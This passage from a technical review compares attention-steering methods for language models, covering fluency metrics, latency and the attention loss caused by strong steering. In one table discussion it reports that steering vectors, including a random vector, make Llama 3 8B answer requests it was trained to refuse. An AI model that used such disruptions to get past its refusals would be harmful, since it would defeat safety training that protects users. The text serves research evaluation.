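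Shorter prompts or smaller batches make this problem much less serious. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B by Zeng and colleagues, PASTA-style reweighting increased peak memory by only about 1%, but it was 2.4 times slower, taking 24.7 milliseconds per token instead of 10.3. This was mainly because it rebuilds the attention matrix for every token the model writes. Editing the stored values avoids this step and took 10.4 milliseconds. SEKA and PRISM-Δ don't need the matrix either, and an edited key stays in memory for the rest of the answer, so they should also avoid the slowdown.

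Ge and colleagues used a different processor, the Nvidia H20. The unsteered Qwen3-8B took 1.18 seconds, SEKA 1.19 and PRISM-Δ 1.48, and both methods used almost no extra memory. These times aren't comparable with those in the table, where the unsteered model took half as long. PRISM-Δ adds 26% to the running time, a percentage increase between those of SEKA and AdaSEKA.

That 26% probably comes from the software. PRISM-Δ multiplies each marked key by a 128 × 128 matrix, which for 288 heads takes about 4.7 million multiplications per marked token. The model performs roughly 8 billion per token. The software could multiply the head weight and the gain into the matrix in advance, so they need not add any work. A more efficient implementation could bring PRISM-Δ close to SEKA's speed.

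### Settings for every task

Both methods need labelled examples for tuning. Li and colleagues chose SEKA's four settings using 500 items each from CounterFact and BiasBios. Ge and colleagues set aside 5,000 CounterFact items. Someone with that many labelled examples could also fine-tune the model or put a few of them in the prompt, but neither group compares steering with those options.

The tuned settings don't carry over from one task to another. For PRISM-Δ, the positive gains run from 0.05 to 6.0, and one model has a gain of −0.30 on Pronoun Change. Even within Gemma3-4B, the gain is 6.0 on CounterFact and 0.30 on Pronoun Change. For an average head, these gains multiply the chosen part of a key by about 6.2 and 1.3 respectively. A real prompt may contain both a disputed fact and an instruction to rewrite something, and the published results don't show which gain to use in that case.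 Ge and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal default.

All five models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how either method behaves in much larger ones. There is also little independent evidence. The closest thing to a replication of SEKA is Ge and colleagues' run of it on BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, which scored 90.92%. Li and colleagues had reported 91.02% on different biographies. No outside group appears to have published a test of PRISM-Δ. Zeng and colleagues compared several kinds of steering in July 2026 but included neither method.

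A replication would take little work, because *PRISM-Delta* supplies projections for all 15 combinations of base model and short benchmark, with the thresholds built in, and lists the gain to use for each. Testing these projections on new prompts, with asterisks as a baseline and one fixed gain across tasks, would address several of the open questions.

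## Measuring the loss of fluency

Steering can make a model follow a highlight but also make its writing less fluent. Accuracy scores mostly don't capture this, so Ge and colleagues also report a fluency score. On BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, the score is 4.638 without steering, 3.681 with SEKA and 4.134 with PRISM-Δ. Steering therefore lowers the score by 0.957 with SEKA and 0.504 with PRISM-Δ. The paper's abstract describes this as halving the fluency cost of steering.

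### Counting two- and three-word sequences

Despite its name, the fluency score measures variety. The software lists every two-word and every three-word sequence in an answer, works out the share *p* of each distinct sequence *g*, and computes

$$H_n = -\sum_g p_n(g)\,\log_2 p_n(g), \qquad \text{Fluency} = \frac{H_2}{3} + \frac{2H_3}{3}$$

*H* is the entropy in bits. It is zero if all the sequences are the same, and log₂ *m* if all *m* sequences are different.

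The score comes from research on editing facts in a model's parameters. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the CounterFact dataset, used it to check whether an edited model had started to repeat itself. That paper credits the measure to *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018), which measured variety because one of its goals was to stop chatbots from giving everyone the same bland reply. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), another fact-editing paper, gives the formula with weights of 2/3 and 4/3. Ge and colleagues halve those weights to get the 1/3 and 2/3 above.

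Entropy doesn't measure grammar. "They holds a doctorate" scores the same as "they hold a doctorate", and shuffling a sentence's words usually leaves its score unchanged. This mattered in the 2022 paper, where fifteen volunteers compared texts from two editing methods with almost identical average scores, 621.9 and 621.4 (apparently multiplied by 100). The volunteers tended to find the first method's text less fluent, and the paper concluded that its automatic measures had missed some of the loss.

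### Longer texts score higher

The score also depends on length, because a longer text can contain more distinct sequences. The table gives the score for four invented texts. The first two are each ten words long: "Winnie takes photographs of people and animals in New York" and "she is a photographer she is a photographer she is".

| Text | Words | H₂ | H₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied sentence | 10 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
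| Repeated phrase | 10 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Longer sentence with no repeats | 20 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.20 |
| The same longer sentence, twice | 40 | 4.31 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

The score distinguishes the varied sentence from the repetitive one when both are the same length. But the 20-word sentence written twice scores slightly higher than the same sentence written once, and much higher than the clean ten-word sentence.

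Real outputs show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues print several LLaMA-7B outputs for the Pronoun Change task under PASTA, with their fluency scores. One repeats "They are a photographer" about twenty times and scores 2.89. Another gives nearly the same sentence three times and scores 4.90. A clean rewrite of a short biography scores 5.58, but a longer answer that finishes the rewrite and then starts copying it scores 5.95.

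Zhang and colleagues used the score only to discard results with an average below 3.0. This cutoff catches severe loops like the first example, but the sentence written three times passes easily. A high score also doesn't mean that the model did the task. GPT-J got its highest score on Pronoun Change, 6.51, when the prompt included a set of worked examples, but it converted only 11.9% of the pronouns.

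### What a drop of one bit can mean

A text of *n* words with no repeated sequences scores

$$\frac{\log_2(n-1)}{3} + \frac{2\log_2(n-2)}{3}$$

This gives 4.66 for a 27-word answer, close to the unsteered Qwen3-4B's score on BiasBios, and 3.74 for a 15-word answer, close to SEKA's score there. The entire drop could therefore come from SEKA's answers being shorter, even if they are just as varied.

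SEKA's lower score could equally come from repetition. A long text that cycles through the same *L* different words scores about log₂ *L*, so the unsteered score corresponds to a loop of about 25 words and SEKA's to a loop of about 13. Either way, a one-bit drop means roughly half as many different sequences.

The lengths of the answers would help to decide between these explanations, but Ge and colleagues give only the limits of 64 new tokens on BiasBios and 128 on Pronoun Change. If the software counted tokens, a 64-token answer with no repeats would score 5.96. The unsteered average is well below that, so the model was probably stopping early or repeating itself even without steering.

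BiasBios is an awkward test for this measure. The prompt ends with "Winnie has the occupation of", and the best continuation is a single word. A method that made the model answer "photographer" and stop would score zero for fluency, because one word contains no two-word sequences.

### The five published settings

In the PRISM-Δ paper, Ge and colleagues report fluency scores for five combinations of three models and two tasks. Li and colleagues published no fluency scores for SEKA, so all the scores here come from the PRISM-Δ paper.

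| Model and task | Unsteered score | SEKA's cost | PRISM-Δ's cost | PRISM-Δ's cost as a share of SEKA's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios | 4.638 | 0.957 | 0.504 | 53% |
| Gemma3-4B, BiasBios | 4.850 | 0.930 | 0.440 | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B, BiasBios | 4.712 | 0.858 | 0.394 | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B, Pronoun Change | 3.635 | 0.679 | 0.425 | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B, Pronoun Change | 3.457 | 0.612 | 0.355 | 58% |

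The pattern is consistent, with PRISM-Δ paying 46% to 63% of SEKA's cost. "Halving" is a fair description of the average.

Ge and colleagues probably copied some of SEKA's BiasBios accuracy figures from Li and colleagues, so SEKA's accuracy and fluency for Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-14B may have been measured on different biographies.

The fluency scores on Pronoun Change are surprisingly low. The unsteered Qwen3-4B has a P. Score of 93.14%, so its answers must keep nearly all the words of the biographies. A copy of a 50-word biography with no repeated sequences would score about 5.6 for fluency, but the model averages 3.635, about the score of a 14-word text with no repeated sequences. Zhang and colleagues measured 6.10 for the unsteered LLaMA-7B on the same task. With SEKA, both models score below 3.0, the cutoff Zhang and colleagues used to discard results, even though SEKA's P. Score on Qwen3-4B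 is 95.18%.

The model may rewrite the biography correctly and then repeat a word or short phrase until it reaches the token limit, which would explain both numbers. Fifty varied tokens followed by 78 copies of a single token would score about 3.2. The P. Score would barely change, because it depends on which of the original words appear in the answer and not on what comes after them. If this explanation is right, the loss of fluency on this task mostly reflects what the model does after finishing the rewrite, and a rule for cutting off the output could prevent much of it. Ge and colleagues don't discuss the low scores, but a few sample outputs would show whether the model repeats itself in this way.

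### A model as judge

In two of the five settings, Ge and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rate the answers from 1 to 5 without showing it any rated examples. It gave one rating for factuality, meaning faithfulness to the highlighted text, and one for coherence, which covers fluency and grammar.

| Method | Factuality, Qwen3-4B on BiasBios | Coherence, Qwen3-4B on BiasBios | Factuality, Gemma3-4B on Pronoun Change | Coherence, Gemma3-4B on Pronoun Change |
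|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.12 | 4.28 | 2.45 | 4.15 |
| SEKA | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.82 | 3.22 |
| PRISM-Δ | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.25 | 3.68 |
| PRISM-ΔV | 3.81 | 4.05 | 4.32 | 3.85 |

Like the entropy scores, the coherence ratings show a smaller loss for PRISM-Δ than for SEKA. On BiasBios, SEKA loses 1.13 points and PRISM-Δ loses 0.50. On Pronoun Change, PRISM-Δ loses about half as much as SEKA. Because the judge rated grammar and readability, these losses are evidence that shorter answers don't fully explain the drop in entropy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a judge may also mark down an answer for being abrupt.

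To check the judge, Ge and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings of 50 texts and found a correlation of 0.87. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.78 and 0.92. That is good agreement overall, but pooling the 50 texts can inflate the correlation. If the sample mixed very good texts with very bad ones, the judge could achieve a high correlation by telling those apart, even if it was unreliable on texts of similar quality. A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is biased towards one method. Ge and colleagues say that the check doesn't establish the judge's reliability for other tasks or scoring criteria.

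### Does value steering protect fluency?

According to the paper's conclusion, value steering "reduces the fluency cost of editing". The entropy scores don't support this.

| Model and task | Cost, values only | Cost, keys only | Cost, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios | −0.028 | 0.504 | 0.522 |
| Gemma3-4B, BiasBios | −0.052 | 0.440 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3-14B, BiasBios | −0.024 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
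| Qwen3-4B, Pronoun Change | −0.047 | 0.425 | 0.437 |
| Gemma3-4B, Pronoun Change | −0.055 | 0.355 | 0.368 |

Steering values alone doesn't reduce fluency and even raises the score slightly. But it also improves accuracy far less than steering keys does, and a smaller effect is expected to do less harm. The claim is about adding values to keys, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Adding values increases the loss of fluency in all five settings, by 0.012 to 0.018. These increases are too small to matter in practice, but they run counter to the claim.

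The claim therefore rests on the judge, which rated PRISM-ΔV above PRISM-Δ for coherence by 0.27 points on BiasBios and 0.17 on Pronoun Change. Both measures could be right, since value steering might make sentences more grammatical without making them more varied. Both variants also use the same key gain in these two settings, which makes the comparison cleaner. But the check on 50 texts helps least with gaps this small, and Ge and colleagues don't give the number of texts behind each average or a margin of error. The result doesn't yet justify turning on value steering to improve fluency, but it does justify having people compare the two variants' outputs side by side.

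### Better directions or gentler steering?

PRISM-Δ might reduce fluency less because its directions are better or because it steers less strongly. Ge and colleagues ran each method at its own tuned settings, so we can't separate the two effects using the published fluency losses.

In the main setting, BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, SEKA stretches marked keys more than PRISM-Δ does. SEKA's tuned gains of 1.00 and 0.80 are halved, so they stretch a marked key by 50% along its positive directions and 40% along its negative ones. PRISM-Δ stretches it by 29% in an average head.

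SEKA also stretches more of the key. The first version of the PRISM-Δ paper shows one head in which SEKA's positive projection keeps 89 of the 128 directions and its negative projection keeps 39, with so little overlap that together they cover almost the entire key. PRISM-Δ's projection in that head keeps 89 directions and leaves the other 39 unchanged. SEKA would lengthen a key with equal strength in every direction by about 47%, compared with about 21% for PRISM-Δ.

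However, PRISM-Δ steers all 288 KV heads, while SEKA appears to steer about 180 in this setting. The total stretch over all steered heads is 90 for SEKA's positive directions alone and 83 for PRISM-Δ. By this measure, the two methods apply similar amounts of steering, but PRISM-Δ spreads it over more heads.

The other four settings look different. The table below, calculated from the published gains, thresholds and average key shifts, shows how much each method stretches a key in an average steered head.

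| Model and task | SEKA, positive directions | SEKA, negative directions | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Gemma3-4B, BiasBios | 40% | 0 | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B, BiasBios | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, Pronoun Change | 8% | 0 | 10% |
| Gemma3-4B, Pronoun Change | 20% | 0 | 26% |

PRISM-Δ loses less fluency than SEKA in every row, but it stretches keys clearly less only in the first. Its stretch is about equal to that of SEKA's positive directions in the third row and larger in the other three, so a smaller stretch in each head can't be the general explanation. The last row is the best evidence for PRISM-Δ, because there it stretches keys more than SEKA, has a higher P. Score, and does better on both entropy and the judge's coherence rating.

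This still doesn't show that the differential directions protect the text's fluency, because the methods also differ in which heads they steer, how many directions they keep and how the software applies the edit. Ge and colleagues ablated the subtraction and the head weights but reported only accuracy. Measuring fluency in the same ablation would be the most direct way to find out which component matters.

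The fluency loss is also only weakly related to the size of the stretch. SEKA loses 0.679 bits on Pronoun Change with an 8% stretch and 0.957 on BiasBios with a stretch about six times as large. PRISM-Δ loses nearly the same amount at 10% as at 45%. The tasks and models differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they are another sign that the score may reflect when answers stop or start to loop.

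### A fairer comparison

A test of the directions alone would use the same prompts, program, heads and number of directions for both methods, and set the gains so that the marked keys lengthen by the same average amount. But users care about the best trade-off between fluency and accuracy that each method can offer. To measure that, a second test would run each complete method at a range of gains, plot fluency against accuracy, and compare their fluency at equal accuracy.

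Both tests would need a better measure of the text. The simplest fix is to make every answer the same length, or to score only the first 30 words of answers at least that long, and to publish the lengths. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts repeated sequences of one to four words. A short, clean answer has few or no repeats, so this count would distinguish it from one stuck in a loop. Long texts contain more repeats, so the count should be divided by the length.

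How a method is tuned also affects its fluency. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to rate the fluency of each method's output from 0 to 2, then chose settings based on the average rating and steering success. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues describe using fluency to choose settings. If SEKA's gains were chosen on accuracy alone, the tuning would not have favoured a slightly weaker setting that produced more fluent text.

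As a first check, one extra run could test whether gentler steering is enough to explain the headline result. On BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, setting SEKA's positive gain to 0.58 and its negative gain to zero would stretch its chosen directions by 29%, the same as PRISM-Δ. Gentler steering would be a sufficient explanation if the fluency score rose from 3.681 to around 4.13 and accuracy stayed high. If the score stayed near 3.7, the directions or the choice of heads would have to explain the result.

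## Why stronger steering damages the output

The attention weights in a row add up to one, so a marked span can gain only what other tokens lose. Suppose the span has a share π of the attention, and an edit adds the same boost *b* to the score of every marked token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the edit multiplies the span's part of the sum by $e^b$ and leaves the rest unchanged. After rescaling, the span's share is

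$$\pi' = \frac{\pi e^b}{\pi e^b + 1 - \pi}$$

The table applies this to a span that starts with 5% of the attention.

| Boost *b* | Span's share | Share left for other tokens | Part of its attention each other token keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 5% |

Raising the boost from 0 to 1 reduces the attention on every other token by 8%, while raising it from 3 to 4 removes nearly half of what is left at 3. The span's share of attention rises fastest when it is one half, which happens here at a boost of about 2.9, so small changes in gain have the most effect around that point.

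Steering reduces attention to every unmarked token by the same proportion, whether or not the token is useful. If the instruction is unmarked, the model may restate the marked fact instead of doing the task. Reduced attention to the last few words can make the model restart the phrase it was writing. Attention sinks also shrink, so heads that would otherwise have contributed almost nothing add information from the marked text. In the strength sweep for focus directions, accuracy fell once the sink received almost no attention.

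When an edit stretches a key, the boost depends on the token's original score. Making the whole key 50% longer adds half of the original score, so a score of 2 gets a boost of 1 and a score of 6 gets a boost of 3. The same gain could therefore raise a span's share of attention from 5% to 13% in one head and from 5% to 51% in another.

### The few tokens a head relies on

*Don't Lose Focus* measures this loss most directly. It studies behaviour steering that adds a fixed vector *r* to every query, as focus directions do. Attention moves whenever *r* lines up with a difference between two keys. To track where it goes, the paper defines a head's focus set as the smallest group of tokens that together hold 80% of its attention, and the tail as the remaining tokens. In ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, the focus set contained fewer than 30 tokens.

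They then steered Llama 3.1 8B with a vector that makes its answers more power-seeking and counted how often the focus set lost attention, where a case is one head at one generated token. At strength 4, the focus set's share of attention fell by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10%.

Stronger steering can make the model overlook facts in the prompt. One school maths question gives the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asks for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it could not answer because the cost of the pizza was missing. At strength 5, for 11 of 100 such questions, it wrongly claimed that information was missing, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

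Preventing attention from moving would avoid the damage, but it would also switch off the steering. It requires *r* to be perpendicular to every difference between keys, and a query vector acts only through those differences. When the researchers tried an approximate version, removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

Their method, SKOP, removes only the part of *r* that moves attention between the focus set and the tail. To find that part, it records keys on 4,000 ordinary examples, subtracts tail keys from focus keys, and averages the outer products of these differences with themselves into a matrix. It then removes from *r* the strongest directions of this matrix, enough to cover 90% of its energy.

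An invented example with two focus tokens and one tail token shows the effect. The focus keys differ from the tail key by (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the direction (1, 0) holds exactly 90% of the energy. SKOP changes the vector (−1, 1) to (0, 1). The last two columns show the change in each token's query-key product.

| Token | Key | With (−1, 1) | With (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus token A | (3, 1) | −2 | +1 |
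| Focus token B | (3, −1) | −4 | −1 |
| Tail token | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The original vector lowers both focus tokens relative to the tail. The corrected vector still favours A over B by the same margin of 2, but no longer lowers the pair as a whole. The researchers suspect that shifts within the focus set account for most of the steering that remains after the correction, although they haven't tested this directly.

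Most of the harmful movement occurs in a minority of heads. SKOP ranks heads by how strongly their steering vector lines up with the focus-tail differences and corrects the vectors in only the top 20%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. TruthfulQA measures how well the steering works, and the other columns measure instruction following, science, common sense and maths.

| Method | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
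|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query vector | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

The plain query vector lowers scores on the four unrelated tests by an average of 33 points, while SKOP lowers them by 4. Some rival methods raised TruthfulQA further, to as much as 81.6, but they lowered the other scores more. The GSM8K scores are the least certain because they come from only 100 questions.

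SKOP also shortens the vectors it corrects, so weaker steering might explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers shortened the original vectors in the same heads to the same length as the corrected ones. The table's last column averages HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Steering at strength 4 | TruthfulQA | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original vectors, all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
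| Original vectors, riskiest 20% of heads off | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All heads, riskiest 20% shortened | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Shortening the edit alone recovers about 7 points of ability and SKOP recovers 33, with almost the same steering effect, so the direction of the edit matters far more than its length. The comparison of PRISM-Δ with SEKA lacks this control and therefore can't separate the effect of better directions from that of gentler steering.

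Long prompts make the problem worse. Another test used steering to make the model put its answer in quotation marks while it searched a long text for a planted fact.

| Prompt length in tokens | Fact found, unsteered | Fact found, query vector | Fact found, SKOP | Quotation marks, query vector | Quotation marks, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 79.8% |
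| 16,000 | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% | 36.4% | 71.6% |

By 16,000 tokens, the plain vector fails at both tasks. SKOP does better, but its retrieval score still drops by almost 10 points. The test covers only one model and one formatting instruction.

SKOP steers behaviour and has no marked span, so its correction doesn't transfer directly to highlighting. SEKA and PRISM-Δ edit only marked keys, so the ratio of attention between any two unmarked tokens stays the same within an edited layer, and the edit can't promote one distractor over another there. It can still draw attention away from the focus set, the tokens a head relies on, if those tokens are unmarked. Nobody appears to have tested this for stretched keys, although it would only require measuring attention to the focus set at several gains.

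### Boosting attention to an instruction

InstABoost, the method proposed in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same number *B* to the score of every instruction token in every head and layer, so the softmax formula describes its effect exactly. The researchers tried multipliers $e^B$ of up to 20 (*B* ≈ 3.0), which would raise a 5% share of attention to 51%.

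Their theory treats a layer as a set of rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt, that compete to update the model's state. If *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply at a given step, the boost increases the force that competing text needs to override the instruction by a factor of about

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

If one rule in 20 comes from the instruction, the factor is 1.3 at *B* = 2 and 3.7 at *B* = 4. Softmax divides the attention of every unmarked token in the opening table by these same factors. A boost therefore can't make the model resist hostile text without also making it neglect useful text, because both result from this reduction in attention.

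The researchers compared InstABoost with steering vectors and other attention methods on 15 tasks, using Llama 3 8B. The table gives success rates for four of the five task groups they report. "Jailbreak" means getting the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. DiffMean and Linear are steering vectors added to the model's internal state.

| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Toxicity |
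|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| DiffMean | 1.5% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 21.0% |
| Linear | 58.0% | 27.0% | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 58.0% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 62.0% |

InstABoost is the most consistent method, though not the best in every column. The steering vectors' scores vary widely between tasks. A random vector scored 82.5% on the jailbreak tasks, higher than any method designed for them, which suggests that almost any large disturbance can break a refusal. The jailbreak scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a method steers.

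Too much strength made different methods fail in different ways. When asked to define art while sounding sad, the model gave a readable answer with DiffMean at strength 0.4, but at 0.6 it fell into a loop about "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief". With SpotLight, the sentences stayed readable, but when the target share rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the model described its sadness and never mentioned art. With InstABoost at a multiplier of 19, the model still answered the question, but somewhat less fluently.

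How the two attention methods spread their boost helps explain why SpotLight makes the model focus too much on the instruction. The table gives the instruction's share of attention after steering at this example's settings.

| Share before steering | SpotLight, target 0.4 | InstABoost, multiplier 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 89% |

SpotLight raises every head's attention to the instruction to roughly the same level, including heads that were attending to the question. InstABoost has the most effect on heads that already attended to the instruction and barely changes the others. Stretching a key should also affect heads unevenly, as InstABoost does, because the boost depends on how well the query already matches the key.

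The researchers suggest that attention methods preserve fluency because they only reweight information already in the prompt, while a steering vector can push the model into a state it never reached in training. SEKA's measured fluency losses show that attention edits can also reduce fluency, although shorter answers may account for some of the losses.

### Cross-entropy as strength grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out mathematically what happens as a steering vector gets stronger. They measured the damage by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Higher values mean worse predictions.

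Their simplified model fits its training data perfectly. Each token has a log-odds value *M*, which is high if the token is more likely in texts that express the target concept than in texts that don't. Steering at strength α multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\alpha M}$ and rescales. The increase in cross-entropy for one context is then

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = \ln\sum_z p_z e^{\alpha M_z} - \alpha\sum_z p_z M_z \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

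There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model is already at the minimum, where the curve is flat. A small amount of steering therefore does almost no damage, and doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. With two equally likely tokens whose log-odds are 1 and −1, the increase is 0.005 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.020 at 0.2. The approximation fails at larger strengths. At a strength of 2, it predicts an increase of 2.0, while the exact increase is 1.33.

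In a real transformer, the damage eventually levels off because the model rescales its final internal vector to a standard size before choosing a token. At very high strength, the steering vector outweighs everything else, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and more steering can't make it any less related to it. Tests on eleven models with a million tokens of web text showed both the U-shape near zero and the plateau. At strength 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens.

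Between these extremes, most tokens first become more likely, then less likely, as strength grows. In the simplified model, words unrelated to the concept reach their peak probability at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a range where the concept is strong and word choice is still varied. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit.

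Their vectors act on the residual stream, and nobody appears to have published the same curve for stretched keys. The flat start should carry over to ordinary text, because it requires only a well-trained model and an edit that grows smoothly from zero. It may not hold on CounterFact, where the unsteered model gives the wrong answer a higher probability and even a little steering improves the prediction.

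Extreme key steering should have a different effect. As the gain on a key grows, softmax shifts all the weight to the marked token that best matches the query along the stretched directions, and the head outputs that token's value. If the query points the other way, the marked tokens would end up with no weight. The output depends on the prompt in both cases, so extreme key steering is more likely to leave a model stuck on the marked words than to produce the same text for every prompt.

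### Steering only where it is needed

If stronger steering causes the damage, one remedy is to steer only what needs correcting. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used system prompts to make the models dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion.

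A simple classifier learns a boundary between good and bad activations along the steering direction. Uniform steering adds the same amount to every token, while the two new methods change only tokens below the boundary. One moves them to a fixed target, and the other mirrors them to the opposite side. The table shows the effect on three invented tokens, with the boundary at 0.

| Position before | Uniform, add 2 | Move to target 1.5 | Mirror |
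|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Uniform steering pushes the third token much farther than necessary. Mirroring moves each token in proportion to how far off it was, so borderline tokens barely change.

All three methods restored most of the honesty and compassion and, at their best settings, kept single answers coherent. However, uniform steering lowered scores on three general ability tests. Mirroring preserved those scores best. Moving tokens to a target also preserved them well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, tokens from neutral prompts fell near or below the boundary, so the method steered text that had nothing to do with honesty.

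Herbster and colleagues also ran conversations of five and ten turns and counted the sentences and four-word sequences repeated from earlier turns. Repetition rises in any long conversation, but it rose most under uniform steering and least under mirroring. In the honesty test, repetition under mirroring stayed close to the unsteered level. In the compassion test, coherence under uniform steering declined over the ten turns. *Steer Like the LLM* describes a related approach that trains a model to set the steering strength at each token position by imitating a written prompt's effect on the activations.

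SEKA and PRISM-Δ edit only the keys of marked tokens, but they stretch a key by the same factor whether or not its span already receives enough attention. The edit is hard to switch off for a single query because every later query uses the same stored key. A method could instead skip marked tokens whose keys already lie far along the chosen directions, but this is untested.

### Edits that stay in memory

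The effects of steering can build up because a model reuses its stored keys and values for the rest of a conversation. When steering adds a vector to the residual stream at every token, later layers compute and store keys and values from the altered activations. Each new token attends to these altered keys and values, and steering then adds the vector again.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a topic over 20-turn conversations. The table gives the share of replies that were both on topic and fluent.

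| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, an adjustment across several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 93% | 80% |
| Written system prompt | 91% | 71% |

The difference-of-means vector failed because the model fell into repetition loops. CCS, the paper's own method, cleans the vector first. It measures how activations vary for the target concept, subtracts the average variation for other concepts, and keeps only the part of the vector along the strongest remaining directions. This resembles the subtraction in PRISM-Δ. In a separate test, the paper built vectors from examples of which about 90% shared one topic. The score fell by 46% with an uncleaned vector and by 12% with CCS. This supports the general idea of removing shared structure, although the test used behaviour vectors rather than keys.

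The loops in the conversations could come from the stored keys and values, but they could also come from the repeated words, which stay in the context. A model that sees a phrase several times tends to write it again. To separate the two causes, one could recompute the keys and values from the same text without steering and check whether the loops continue.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that a single edit to stored keys and values avoids the build-up, because the model never transforms them again. In a small Llama model, accuracy on science questions changed little as the key strength went from 0 to 0.4. The best key strength was 0.3, and the best value strength was about 6, twenty times as large. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Steering the stored keys at strength 1.0 cut coherence to 27%, so the researchers then steered only the values. Keys probably tolerate less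 steering because their scores pass through an exponential, whereas values are simply averaged into the output.

Both studies add vectors to the store, while highlighting stretches vectors already in it. Li and colleagues also edit the keys earlier, while the model is still processing the prompt. A stretched key in one layer changes the vectors of later prompt tokens, and those changes feed into the keys of the next layer, so the edit can compound across layers, unlike an edit made after the prompt. It shouldn't compound from turn to turn, because SEKA stretches each marked key once per layer and doesn't stretch the keys of newly written tokens.

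Marks can still pile up if the user adds one in every turn, and each new mark takes attention from both the older marks and the unmarked text. Suppose each marked span starts with 2% of the attention and gets a boost of 2. A single span would rise to 13%. With five marked spans in the store, each would rise to only 9%, and the unmarked text would drop to 55%.

A chat program could remove an old highlight by reversing the change to the stored key. If PRISM-Δ had stretched the chosen part of the key by 29%, multiplying that part by 1/1.29, or about 0.78, would restore the original, provided the program accounts for position encoding. But the keys and values of later tokens would keep traces of the emphasis unless the model reprocessed those tokens.
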